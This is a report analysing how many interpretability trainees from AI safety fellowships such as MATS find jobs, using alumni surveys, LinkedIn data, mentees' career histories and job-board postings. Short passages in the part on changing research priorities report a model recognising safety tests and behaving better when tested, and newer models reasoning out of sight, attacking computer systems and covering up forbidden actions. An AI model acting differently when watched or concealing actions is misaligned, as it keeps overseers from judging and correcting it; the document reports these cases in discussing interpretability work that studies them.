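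Interpretability may also have been growing faster than the rest of the field. Six of the ten employers in McAleese's interpretability category were founded in 2024: Goodfire, Transluce, Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex and Decode Research. By September 2025 they had 57 FTEs, all added within at most 21 months, or 33 or more a year. Anthropic's team grew from about four people to at least 25 in roughly four years, which adds another five a year. The total is 38 new posts a year before counting departures, compared with 26 at a growth rate of 21%.

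Projecting that pace forward would be rash. The table has no interpretability organisation founded in 2025, so much of the growth came from one unusual year. Unless startups and nonprofits keep appearing at that year's rate, new posts will have to come from existing employers, and McAleese's method cannot measure how fast they are hiring.

A fellow's chances also depend on how many openings suit a beginner. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior positions became a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its staff came to rely on AI agents. By August 2026, the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The finding covers all technical jobs at Anthropic, and a smaller share of a fast-growing total can still mean more junior jobs. But if Anthropic's interpretability team has followed this pattern, a smaller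 share of its new posts will suit someone with three months of research experience.

Not all 85 trainees will compete for these jobs, so the number of trainees per opening is not an unemployment rate. Some will prefer another branch of AI safety, some will start a PhD, and some will not meet employers' standards. If a third dropped out for these reasons, 57 would remain, which equals the number of openings in the third row of the table. With McAleese's own count and no staff departures, those 57 would be competing for 26 jobs.

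## Alumni surveys and career tracking: how many found work

Staff counts from 2025 suggest that about three people finish interpretability training for every new interpretability post. If many of them were out of work, surveys of former fellows should show it. MATS has surveyed its former fellows several times, and a few others have made their own counts. None of the published results separates people who trained in interpretability from everyone else, so the rates below are for AI safety fellows in general. Most are for MATS fellows, who may well do better than average.

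### The 2024 MATS survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (getting AI systems to do what people intend, or limiting the harm if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total in the field to 78%.

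The 49% includes both interns and permanent employees, and MATS told a reader that it generally included people on safety teams at frontier labs. The line between safety work and other AI work was also unclear. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), though two of them answered too late to be counted in the published percentages. In job descriptions that MATS published, one said they were on Anthropic's pretraining team, another said they did "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third said they worked with safety start-ups at an incubator.

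The remaining 22%, or 16 people, were not necessarily out of work. One was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

In the MATS survey, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is 25 people at most. The other 46% of respondents include people who never applied, such as those who went straight back to a PhD, so the survey can't provide a rejection rate. 39% of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations, but this is a weak sign of unmet demand because people with jobs may want those too.

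### What the missing replies could hide

More than half of the alumni did not reply. If the 72 who did were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni (72 ÷ 0.46), including about 85 who did not reply. Of the 72, 56 worked on alignment, either at an organisation or independently. The share of all alumni working on alignment depends on what the other 85 or so were doing.

| Non-respondents in alignment work | All alumni in alignment work |
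|---|---|
| None of the 85 | 56 of 157 (36%) |
| 39%, half the respondents' rate | 89 of 157 (57%) |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 122 of 157 (78%) |
| All 85 | 141 of 157 (90%) |

So the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. By the same calculation, the share who were working or interning, not counting the independents, could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

Neither extreme is likely, since the 85 must have included both people in the field and people who had left it. People who have moved on have less reason to answer a survey from their old programme, and people with bad news may not want to report it. Job-seekers might reply in the hope of help while busy lab employees ignore the email, which would partly offset this bias. On balance, the true figure was probably below 78%, but there is no good way to say how far below.

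MATS knew the data were incomplete. In 2024 it said it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, since that information is usually public. A full lookup would remove most of the problem, at least for people whose work can be found in public sources.

### Extension fellows, five months on

A smaller follow-up had a more worrying result. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension phase about five months after the phase ended on 25 July 2024. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were unemployed.

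MATS defined employment broadly, as any paid position in a company, a university or another programme that provided an income and "professional engagement". The three had found no such position after a period longer than an ordinary pause between jobs. MATS called this a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It also cited the gap between the number of safety positions and the number of interested researchers, and said some fellows had no backup plan or lacked technical skills.

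Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, one was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety, and one had co-founded Decode Research. MATS gives two different figures for the share at established organisations, 6% and about 17%. The higher figure represents three people and would bring the total to 18.

Eighteen people are too few to estimate an unemployment rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of similar fellows, three unemployed out of 18 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 41%. They were not a random sample, because half the cohort did not take part. Depending on how the other 18 fared, between three and 21 of the 36 fellows were unemployed, or 8% to 58%.

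At the end of the extension, 16 fellows told MATS what they hoped to do next, and almost all wanted to join an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. Most of the cohort aimed for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but outside safety. At least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed.

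This looks like a surplus, at least at the labs, because people with up to seven months of research training wanted those jobs and didn't get them. But according to MATS, some lacked the skills, so not all of them count towards an oversupply. At least 60% of the fellows worried about requirements such as three to five years of engineering experience. The evidence also comes from a single cohort in 2024, when the extension was shorter and the labs' safety teams were smaller.

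### Independent research: a choice or hidden unemployment

Independent researchers made up 29% of respondents in the 2024 survey and 33% in the extension follow-up. How they are counted affects the share reported as having found work more than almost anything else. The same survey category could include someone with a year's grant who turned down a job to pursue an idea no employer would support, and someone living on savings while applying for jobs.

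Some alumni probably choose independent research. One told MATS in 2024 about roughly ten project ideas to pursue independently. Many people in this field also work independently before any fellowship. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows how they might otherwise have spent those months, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned it with one. Fellows could give several answers, so the two groups may overlap. For such people, a return to independent research isn't obviously a setback, but it isn't obviously progress either, since they could have done it without the training.

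For others, independent research was a stopgap. In the extension follow-up, MATS reported that several fellows were doing it while they looked for permanent positions. Most fellows considering independent research worried about its stability. Some felt they were taking large personal risks to get into the field at all. In the 2024 survey, one alum said they had spent years applying for any safety position that fitted their constraints and had found short-term grants "too stressful". Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

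The forum post *Stop Applying And Get To Work* urges people to begin the work they think needs doing instead of waiting for a vacancy. An unemployed applicant who follows this advice after repeated rejections becomes an independent researcher with no change in income. Some can work this way for a while. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend, which suggests that a fair number had savings or other support.

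The headline rates depend heavily on how many independent researchers chose to work that way. If all six in the extension follow-up did, three of the 18 respondents (17%) lacked the work they wanted, because they had no job. If none did, the figure was nine out of 18 (50%). In the 2024 survey, the share with a place in the field is between 49% and 78%.

Asking alumni who pays them and whether they would take a job if offered one would mostly settle whether they have found work. Living on a grant is a better sign than living on savings, because a funder has judged the plan worth funding. But grants end, often within a year, and their holders are then back on the job market.

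### MATS's later figures

MATS has since published higher numbers, with less detail. According to a 2025 MATS recruitment notice, 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. More than 200 were at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and 10% of the pre-2025 graduates had co-founded a safety or security start-up that was still active.

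In January 2026, Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that he thought 98% were employed in some capacity. He added that some of the 80% were independent researchers with grants, so "permanent jobs" is too strong. The 80% is more comparable to the 78% from 2024 than to the 49%.

Taken at face value, Kidd's percentages mean that about 357 fellows were in AI safety, 80 worked elsewhere and nine had no work. Nine out of 446 without work is far better than three out of 18, but part of the gap is probably due to timing, because the 18 had been out of the programme for five months, while many of the 446 had had years to find some kind of work. If there were more researchers than jobs, most of the people affected would be among the 80 who worked elsewhere, and the percentages do not show how many of them had wanted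 to stay in AI safety.

It is also unclear who the 80% covers. Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows, but the recruitment notice applied it only to people who had graduated before 2025. The larger group includes 98 fellows from summer 2025, who had only just left. If the usual 75% of them entered the extension phase, about 74 fellows, or 17% of the 446, were still in it when Kidd spoke. They had an income and were doing safety research, but they had not yet had to find a job.

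By late 2026, MATS was reporting that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni worked in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The phrase sounds narrower than "AI safety", but the change of wording may mean nothing, because the phrase is MATS's current full name without the word "machine".

The fall from 80% to 75% could reflect a tighter market. If the older alumni, about 344 people, stayed at 80%, then only about 58% of the 102 or so who joined in 2025 can have been in the field, given the 75% average for all 446. Many of those newer alumni would have finished their extensions during 2026 and might still have been looking for work. Alternatively, the newer alumni may have done as well as the older ones, and some people from every cohort left the field. Both percentages are rounded and the definitions may have changed, so a five-point drop is weak evidence for either explanation.

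Another MATS survey, sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025, does not yet help because its published figures conflict with each other and with other sources. They appear in an unsigned online analysis of fellow selection, MATS (2026), with a generation date of 10 May 2026. The analysis uses 106 of the survey's 123 replies. Its table of outcomes gives separate shares for people at AI safety organisations and people at frontier labs. Across the cohorts, these work out at about 101 and 86 people out of 106, so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. The frontier-lab share of 81% is also far out of line with every other source. The text beside the table gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", but no cohort in the table is below 83%.

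The categories contain an error, so the employment figures are only a starting point for further checking until someone corrects it. A third of the 106 respondents also belonged to the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they answered during the programme or just after it, and some may have named their MATS placement as their current work. The analysis includes a sensible warning to treat the survey results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

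### What LinkedIn profiles add

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles, so it doesn't depend on survey replies. He gathered the profiles of 647 fellows in summer 2025 and found, in a preliminary count, that roughly 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

That matches MATS's figure, but the agreement offers only limited reassurance. When a reader asked in the comments on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* how he had defined working in AI safety, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He had extracted the data with AI tools and classified it using his own judgement, and he called the result directional. He also estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. If he counted them as working in AI safety, the share in clear safety roles was closer to 75%.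 At least 192 of the 647 profiles came from governance programmes, whose fellows mostly weren't competing for interpretability jobs.

The larger problem is that many alumni are missing from the data. Clay estimated that only a third to a half of all alumni listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. One reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suspected that people who had left AI safety were more likely to drop MATS from their profiles, because the name means little to employers outside the field. The reader also suggested that some senior researchers might remove it to avoid unsolicited messages, but thought this less likely.

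The 80% retention rate represents about 518 of the 647 alumni with profiles, and it assumes that alumni without profiles stayed in the field at a similar rate. As with the 2024 survey, we can calculate a lower bound by assuming that none of them stayed. The true rate would then be 40% if the profiles cover half of all alumni, or 27% if they cover a third. Both figures are surely too low, but they show how much the missing alumni could change the estimate.

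LinkedIn data can also be misleading about the people it includes. A profile may still show a job months after it ended, and someone between jobs can easily list themselves as an "independent researcher". The 647 include people who were still in a fellowship at the time, who would therefore appear to work in AI safety.

Zurek reviewed both 80% figures for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. She thought it quite unlikely that the true rate across full-length fellowships was much above 80%, and saw several reasons it might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do. If so, the graduates about whom least is known are also the most likely to have had trouble finding work.

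### People who do another fellowship

Repeat fellowships may also be a sign that fellows are queuing for jobs. A fellow who can't find a job can apply for a second fellowship, which pays a stipend and looks respectable on a CV. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the only figures across several programmes. Of the 647 fellows, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards, and the rate varied a good deal between the programmes that train technical researchers.

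| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 10 (14.9%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 3 (9.7%) |
| MATS | 218 | 15 (6.9%) |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 72 (11.1%) |

These rates are somewhat too low, since people in the middle of a fellowship had not had time to do another. If the summer 2025 MATS cohort was as likely as earlier ones to be on LinkedIn, about 48 of the 218 MATS profiles belonged to it. Without them, the MATS rate rises from 6.9% to about 9%. A reader who had looked at MATS's cohorts added that, on average, about 10% of each had done MATS before. If Clay counted only moves to a different programme, the MATS rate leaves these people out.

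Clay thought a repeat rate above 10% did not look very efficient. Two readers disagreed. One compared repeat fellowships to the several internships an undergraduate might do before choosing an employer. The other thought it natural that some career changes take six months and others three. ERA's numbers partly support them. Twice as many ERA fellows did a fellowship afterwards as had done one before, as you would expect if people use ERA as a first step towards a more selective programme.

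The pattern is reversed at MATS, so a second placement there is harder to explain as a step up. Some fellows in the spring 2024 extension wondered whether to join MATS again as their "best, realistic option", which sounds like a substitute for a job. Another of Clay's readers asked how many repeat fellows came back mainly for the money and would have preferred a grant, but nobody has counted them. Even if all 72 repeat fellows had wanted a job and failed to find one, they would be a ninth of the sample, so they could not make up most of a large surplus of job-seekers.

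### Evidence from ARENA and Anthropic

ARENA is a five-week course for people early in their move into AI safety, with one week on interpretability. On the last day of the course that ended in June 2026, ARENA asked its 26 participants about their plans. Six had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying and five intended to apply. The remaining participant planned to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

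All six confirmed jobs predated the course, so they can't be a result of it. The other 20 people can't usefully be counted as unemployed, because many were students and the course had only just ended. Results from the autumn 2025 course were similar. Four participants told ARENA they had offers, some for work they were already doing, and 23 were applying or planning to. These surveys measure how many people want safety jobs, and finding out how many get them would require a later follow-up.

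Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 came from what it calls "AI safety work or fellowships", a label that includes independent researchers and people who had recently finished another programme. People can therefore take a course like this between positions, and such a broad label can make them look employed.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from its past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The company knows whom it hired, so missing survey replies don't affect this figure. The rate is high for a single employer, especially since some of the 2024 extension fellows tried and failed to get into frontier labs. Anthropic's fellows had an advantage because they had already worked for months with the people who would be hiring them. The company says it has helped many others into full-time safety work elsewhere but gives no number, so the outcomes of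 up to 65% of fellows remain unclear.

### What the rates imply for interpretability trainees

MATS's overall figures aren't broken down by research area, but they make mass unemployment among its interpretability alumni very unlikely. MATS had trained between 116 and 232 people in interpretability by January 2026. If Kidd's figure of 98% employed is right, about nine MATS fellows had no work. Even if all nine had trained in interpretability, the unemployment rate would be only 8% among 116 people, or 4% among 232. The rate could be much higher if the 98% is badly wrong or counts many unpaid independent researchers as employed.

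The retention figures are much less useful, because they give almost no information about how many interpretability trainees stayed in AI safety. An 80% rate leaves about 89 fellows outside the field. If there were 116 interpretability trainees and they included all 89 of those fellows, only 27 (23%) would have stayed. If they included none of them, all 116 would have stayed, so the retention rate for interpretability trainees could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

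These studies also count a fellow who stays in AI safety as a success, even one who trained in interpretability, failed to find a post there and took a job in evaluations. This probably explains how retention can be 75% to 80% when there are three trainees for each new interpretability post. The other branches of technical safety were together adding far more posts than interpretability was, and PhD places, grants and new start-ups took in still more people.

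The closest thing to a result for interpretability is MATS's remark in the 2024 survey that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to continue in research. This suggests that many of them wanted interpretability work but doesn't show how many found it. Clay offers his raw data to people who apply for it, so someone could match each technical fellow's project to their current job. This would give the missing retention rate, but it wouldn't show how many people left interpretability by choice.

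## Career histories: whether researchers were forced to change field

About 75% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, by MATS's latest count, but this figure does not show how many left interpretability unwillingly. Individual career histories can show which way people moved, and sometimes why. The best-documented group is the junior researchers Neel Nanda has mentored, mainly through MATS.

### Where Nanda's mentees went

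In mid-2025, Nanda told prospective applicants that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, of whom seven were doing interpretability research at frontier labs and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin described the outcomes less precisely, saying that seven were at frontier companies and several were in important government or regulatory roles.

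Joseph Bloom is presumably one of the two team leads. His alumni profile in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* gives his title as Head of Model Transparency at the institute and names Nanda as his mentor. Two other people profiled there, Robert Krzyzanowski and Cody Rushing, wrote interpretability papers with Nanda, according to the publication list of Arthur Conmy, another former mentee. Krzyzanowski's profile describes him as an independent researcher focused on mechanistic interpretability. Rushing went to work on AI control at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Nanda probably mentored both, and the table below is based on that assumption.

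| Outcome | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in interpretability | 9 | seven at frontier labs, Bloom, Krzyzanowski |
| Moved to other safety work | 1 | Rushing |
| In AI safety, subject unclear | 1 | the other team lead at the AI Security Institute |
| Moved to capabilities or other work | 0 | |
| Unknown | about 39 | |

With so many unknowns, the share who stayed in interpretability could be anywhere from 18% (9 of 50) to 98% (49 of 50). That range is too wide to support any claim about how often researchers were forced to change field.

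The 39 are not necessarily out of work. About eight of the 50 were probably still in Nanda's summer 2025 cohort. He says his past fellows include professors and start-up founders, some of whom presumably had jobs to go back to. But Nanda cited the figures for labs and government to encourage people to apply, so he had little reason to mention anyone who gave up. The MATS profiles are testimonials with the same bias, and there are only 13 for the 527 people MATS had trained by then.

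Conmy's list names well over a dozen other people who wrote papers with Nanda, and looking up their current jobs would reduce the count in the unknown row. But even a complete tally would cover an unusually fortunate group, because Nanda chooses his fellows through a long and competitive trial and runs one of the teams that might hire them.

### Four careers

Arthur Conmy's involvement in interpretability has changed over time. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked at Redwood Research from 2022 to 2023, and spent part of 2023 at MATS and in independent research before joining Google DeepMind's interpretability team. By mid-2025 he led its work on applied interpretability. In June 2026, he described his job as post-training to better align Gemini, Google's main AI model, and wrote that he had "previously" done interpretability, although his career summary still placed him on the interpretability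 team. He has since moved to Anthropic. On his MATS mentor page for the winter 2027 cohort, he offers fellows projects that test interpretability techniques on safety problems.

Conmy's job in June is hard to classify because post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour, can make a product both safer and more useful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda argued that most good safety research has commercial value, because customers also want models that do what they intend. If so, "other safety work" and "capabilities" cannot be clearly separated. Conmy's reasons for moving are not public, but a shortage of interpretability posts is an unlikely explanation, because he already had an interpretability job when his work changed and he went on co-writing interpretability papers.

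Joseph Bloom has a double degree in computational biology and statistics. He maintained one widely used software package for interpretability experiments and wrote another. Nanda mentored him in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and in January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed him at Decode Research, one of the smallest interpretability nonprofits. He now works at the AI Security Institute on interpretability, how well people can monitor AI systems, and the risk of losing control of them. McAleese counts everyone at the institute under evaluations, so a tally of careers by employer would wrongly record Bloom as having left interpretability.

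Cody Rushing moved from interpretability to AI control. Rushing, Conmy and Callum McDougall jointly led *Copy Suppression*, an interpretability paper written with Nanda about one type of component in language models. McDougall later co-wrote the DeepMind team's strategy post, Conmy went to DeepMind and then Anthropic, and Rushing, still an undergraduate, started working with Redwood on control. Rushing's profile praises MATS for "the space to pursue useful research directions", which makes the move sound like a choice. The profile doesn't mention any interpretability jobs that Rushing sought or was refused.

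Marius Hobbhahn had done a PhD in machine learning and some independent alignment research before he joined MATS in winter 2022–23, where his mentor was Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, rather than Nanda. He published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability, then co-founded Apollo Research, a London safety organisation, and became its chief executive. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust each other and the programme let them see one another's work first.

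Hobbhahn gave up day-to-day interpretability research, but his move created more interpretability jobs than it left vacant. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had six co-authors who worked at Apollo. MATS lists two more organisations that alumni founded, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs, and both do at least some interpretability work. However, not everyone without a job can found an organisation. MATS staff said in 2024 that many alumni were having serious trouble raising money for new projects. In the same discussion, someone estimated that $300,000 would cover salaries and computing for a team of three for about nine months, and the staff thought that figure was somewhat low.

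### A changed view of what matters

None of these four people is known to have left because there was no interpretability job for them. Researchers also move because they come to think other work matters more, which is a voluntary change, or because their employer changes direction. A move prompted by the employer can be voluntary or forced, depending on whether the researcher agrees with the new direction and could find interpretability work elsewhere.

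Nanda stayed in the field but grew more pessimistic about "ambitious" interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model completely. MATS dates this change to mid-2024, and Nanda explained it in his December 2025 talk. His team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many simpler features. For the first half of the year, they tried to improve the tool's scores on measures such as how accurately it reconstructed the activations, and he doesn't think he learned much from that work.

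The researchers then tried the tool on practical tasks. It was good at suggesting explanations when they had no idea why a model behaved as it did. When they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better, including the linear probes that beginners learn in their first weeks.

Nanda's other example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed to behave perfectly in safety tests but had detected that it was being tested. Researchers there compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. This largely stopped the model from treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour properly. Nanda thought the field's efforts at complete reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to that result.

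Of the 18 papers and posts from 2024 on Conmy's publication list, 11 have sparse autoencoders in the title, compared with none of the nine from 2026. Many of his co-authors on the earlier papers were newcomers, and anyone who had learned little besides sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have needed to retrain within two years to stay close to this group's work.

### Employers that changed direction

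Nanda's change of view became his team's policy. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, announced that the DeepMind team had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from problems that it expects to matter for the safety of much more powerful AI, picks those that suit its skills, and measures progress on tasks that researchers can test today. It still does exploratory work, but with a time limit. Nanda said the team aims to check after two weeks whether a project has produced something the team can validate, and otherwise changes its approach or drops the project.

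Smith and colleagues say that this broader agenda includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability, and that interpretability researchers' skills have transferred well to that work. Someone on the team could therefore change subject without changing jobs, and would count as having left interpretability only if the field is defined narrowly.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think at different levels of detail.

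One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so people who read only its outputs may miss more. The team also has more misbehaviour to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

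These are reasons to hire people who can inspect activations. They are less encouraging for someone who trained to reverse-engineer models completely, because two of the main lab employers have moved away from that goal. There may be more interpretability posts than before but fewer of the kind that person wanted. Taking one of the new posts would mean reluctantly changing research agenda, but not being forced to change field.

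An employer can also close its team. Apollo is the case to check, because in 2024 Nanda named it among the main places outside the frontier labs to do mechanistic interpretability. At least two of the six Apollo researchers who co-wrote *Open Problems* have since left. By December 2025, Bilal Chughtai had co-written the DeepMind team's post. Stefan Heimersheim went to FAR AI, left in February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his profile on FAR AI's website.

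They may have left because of a closure, a change in Apollo's priorities or better offers, but there is no public explanation. Both stayed in the field. Heimersheim, who has a PhD in astronomy, had worked at Apollo on breaking a model's parameters into understandable parts and on detecting deception. His publications at FAR AI include a way of using interpretability to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Both men were experienced, published researchers, and a junior colleague might have found it harder to move.

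Goodfire has been in talks with OpenAI, so it is more likely to be acquired than to close. A new owner could redirect its research, which would put its staff in the same position as the DeepMind and Anthropic teams, except that the decision would come from outside the company.

### What fellows wanted in 2024

Before a career fair, MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort which organisations they would like to see there. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top, which is a little evidence of which jobs fellows wanted.

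MATS staff explained the result partly by what the fellows were working on. In that cohort, 44% did interpretability, 18% worked on evaluations and demonstrations of AI risks, and 17% worked on oversight and control. The labs had leading teams in interpretability and oversight. (The 44% is a share of fellows, so it is a better guide to how many people trained in interpretability than the 52% of presentations that featured it. Applied to all 446 fellows, it would lower the top of the range for MATS from 232 to about 196.)

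The staff's impression was that fellows generally liked the idea of working at a government AI safety institute or an evaluations organisation, but would rather continue their current research. If that is right, an interpretability fellow who moved into evaluations was often taking an acceptable second choice. Such a move is somewhere between forced and free, and it may be the most common kind that the retention figures don't show.

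The evidence on whether fellows wanted to change subject is thin. It consists of what staff gathered from conversations with the whole cohort, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Staff also said it would be odd for fellows to be eager to drop an agenda a few months after competing hard to work on it. One critic suspected that some people chose subjects labs care about because they wanted to work at a lab. Such people might prefer a lab job in another subject to an interpretability job at a nonprofit.

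Nanda, who had supervised many of the interpretability fellows, said at the time that fellows often, but not always, wanted to stay in the field they had trained in. So someone who trained with him and now works on something else may have switched willingly.

Some fellows have to change plans before their careers begin. In summer 2025, five people who got through Nanda's trial phase but not into his research group found other mentors at MATS, though he does not say whether those mentors worked on interpretability. For the winter 2027 cohort, Conmy plans to interview people from the trial whom Nanda cannot take, which would give some of them a second chance to stay in interpretability.

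### Accounts of long searches

Some people have written about their own unsuccessful searches, but none of these accounts clearly describes a forced pivot out of interpretability.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg describes applying for short-term research assistant jobs for several years with some success, then applying in AI safety for a few months, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". The project descriptions Garg read while applying became a dataset of what four fellowships were offering. It is unclear whether Garg had any interpretability training. The AI safety search was short, and it seems to have been for temporary placements with a mentor, which would make it evidence of how hard it is to get into training.

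In an older account of a longer search, the writer left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 with a grant to spend a year learning to do alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and competition for jobs rose sharply. About a year after that, the writer had done some temporary work for an underfunded organisation and had sometimes reached the final interview at big labs, but had no lasting position. Rejection emails usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each job.

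The writer estimated the chance of success at 0.25% at best, but was still unsure whether to give up. That estimate would be correct only if employers picked at random, and someone who reaches final interviews is doing far better than a random applicant. The account doesn't mention interpretability training, so it is evidence that the field in general is crowded.

A more recent sign that some trained people are waiting to join frontier labs is a residency programme that accepted applications until 31 October 2026. It offers 6 to 24 months of research support, and its intended applicants include MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. The organisers do not say how many such alumni there are, which subjects they trained in or why they cannot join. The reason could be a visa problem rather than a rejection.

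These accounts also cannot be used to estimate how often researchers were forced to change field, and their bias differs from that of the MATS profiles. People rarely write a post about an uneventful job search. Those who gave up and took work elsewhere, whose accounts would matter most here, may not want to write about it.

### Interpretability as preparation for other jobs

Researchers who moved into ordinary machine-learning work could also have planned to do so from the start. One critic has argued that interpretability prepares people for standard machine-learning engineering better than any other branch of alignment research, and that a fair number of young researchers choose it partly for that reason. The critic thought this explained why there were so many interpretability researchers. Having a well-paid job to fall back on makes it less risky to enter a crowded field.

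The critic similarly claimed that Anthropic and Google DeepMind support junior interpretability positions partly because the people in them may later move to capabilities work. If both claims were true, many departures from interpretability would not be a sign that the job market had failed.

The replies were mixed. One sceptic found it plausible that some people learn interpretability with a later move in mind, but doubted that DeepMind supported Nanda's mentoring to recruit capabilities staff. The same person found that motive more believable for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. Someone else suggested that the critic had cause and effect backwards, since people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering may pick interpretability once they decide to work on safety. Either explanation would produce a group of researchers who could easily get engineering jobs, so the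 skills of interpretability trainees are not evidence for one over the other.

Some evidence about motives comes from the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort. MATS asked mentors to rate out of ten how committed each fellow was to reducing the risks of AI. The median was 8, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 described someone who was partly motivated but might switch focus if the work became too personally inconvenient. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher.

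The critic would expect roughly this if people who want a conventional career are drawn to mentors at large companies. But 15% of a cohort of 63 is only about nine people, the ratings cover every research subject, and lab mentors may have marked more harshly. MATS staff thought harsher marking and a real difference had probably both contributed.

In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, and 30 credited it with strengthening their CVs. Either benefit would help as much in a safety job as in any other.

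The jobs people took are better evidence than their possible intentions, and they make the critic's case look weaker. Only three alumni in the 2024 survey said they worked on capabilities, and none of the mentees in the table above is known to have left for such work, although people who did leave are the most likely to be missing from both the survey and the table. MATS staff also knew of an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a frontier lab and moved back to safety projects as soon as possible.

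## Job advertisements: which skills employers list

People who trained in interpretability but could not find a job in it may have lacked something employers wanted. Job advertisements are the most public record of what employers want. Two large datasets cover AI safety jobs and frontier labs in general, and a handful of advertisements cover interpretability specifically.

### Three years of postings on one job board

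A 2026 analysis covers the skill tags on 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board tags each posting with the skills that matter most for it, usually one to three. Research was the most common tag, on 43% of postings, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), operations (19%), and information security (19%). The most common pairs were research with policy (414 postings) and research with software engineering (362).

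The analysis shows how often employers want a researcher who is also an engineer. It can't show how many interpretability jobs there were, because the board has no tag for interpretability or any other research subject, and its "research" tag includes policy research. The figures in the last column below come from dividing the analyst's counts.

| Employer | Postings | Tagged research | Research postings also tagged software engineering |
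|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 239 (37%) | 111 (46%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 117 (54%) | 45 (38%) |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 (47%) | 43 (21%) |
| Universities | 229 | 196 (86%) | 23 (12%) |
| All postings | 3,654 | 1,571 (43%) | 362 (23%) |

Labs asked for engineering skill in nearly half of their research postings, about four times the rate at universities. This fits Nanda's warning that industry labs require much stronger engineering skills than academic groups do. The real difference is probably smaller, because the tags record only the main skills. A university job that involves programming all day could easily have only the research tag.

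Among the 349 leadership postings, which the analyst identified by title words such as "Chief", "Head" or "Director", 52% listed management as a skill and only 9% listed research. The analyst concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to fill such posts. That may be right for people who run organisations, but the figures are weak evidence about research leaders, since the search would miss titles such as "research lead" or "research manager". The 148 postings tagged with both research and management are closer to the senior posts that limit how many juniors a lab can supervise. They make up 4% of all postings, though the analyst suspected that senior jobs are often never advertised on the board.

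### What the frontier labs advertise

Information security was the most common tag on the labs' postings, at 49%, ahead of software engineering and research. But 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, so these figures describe only the lab vacancies it selected.

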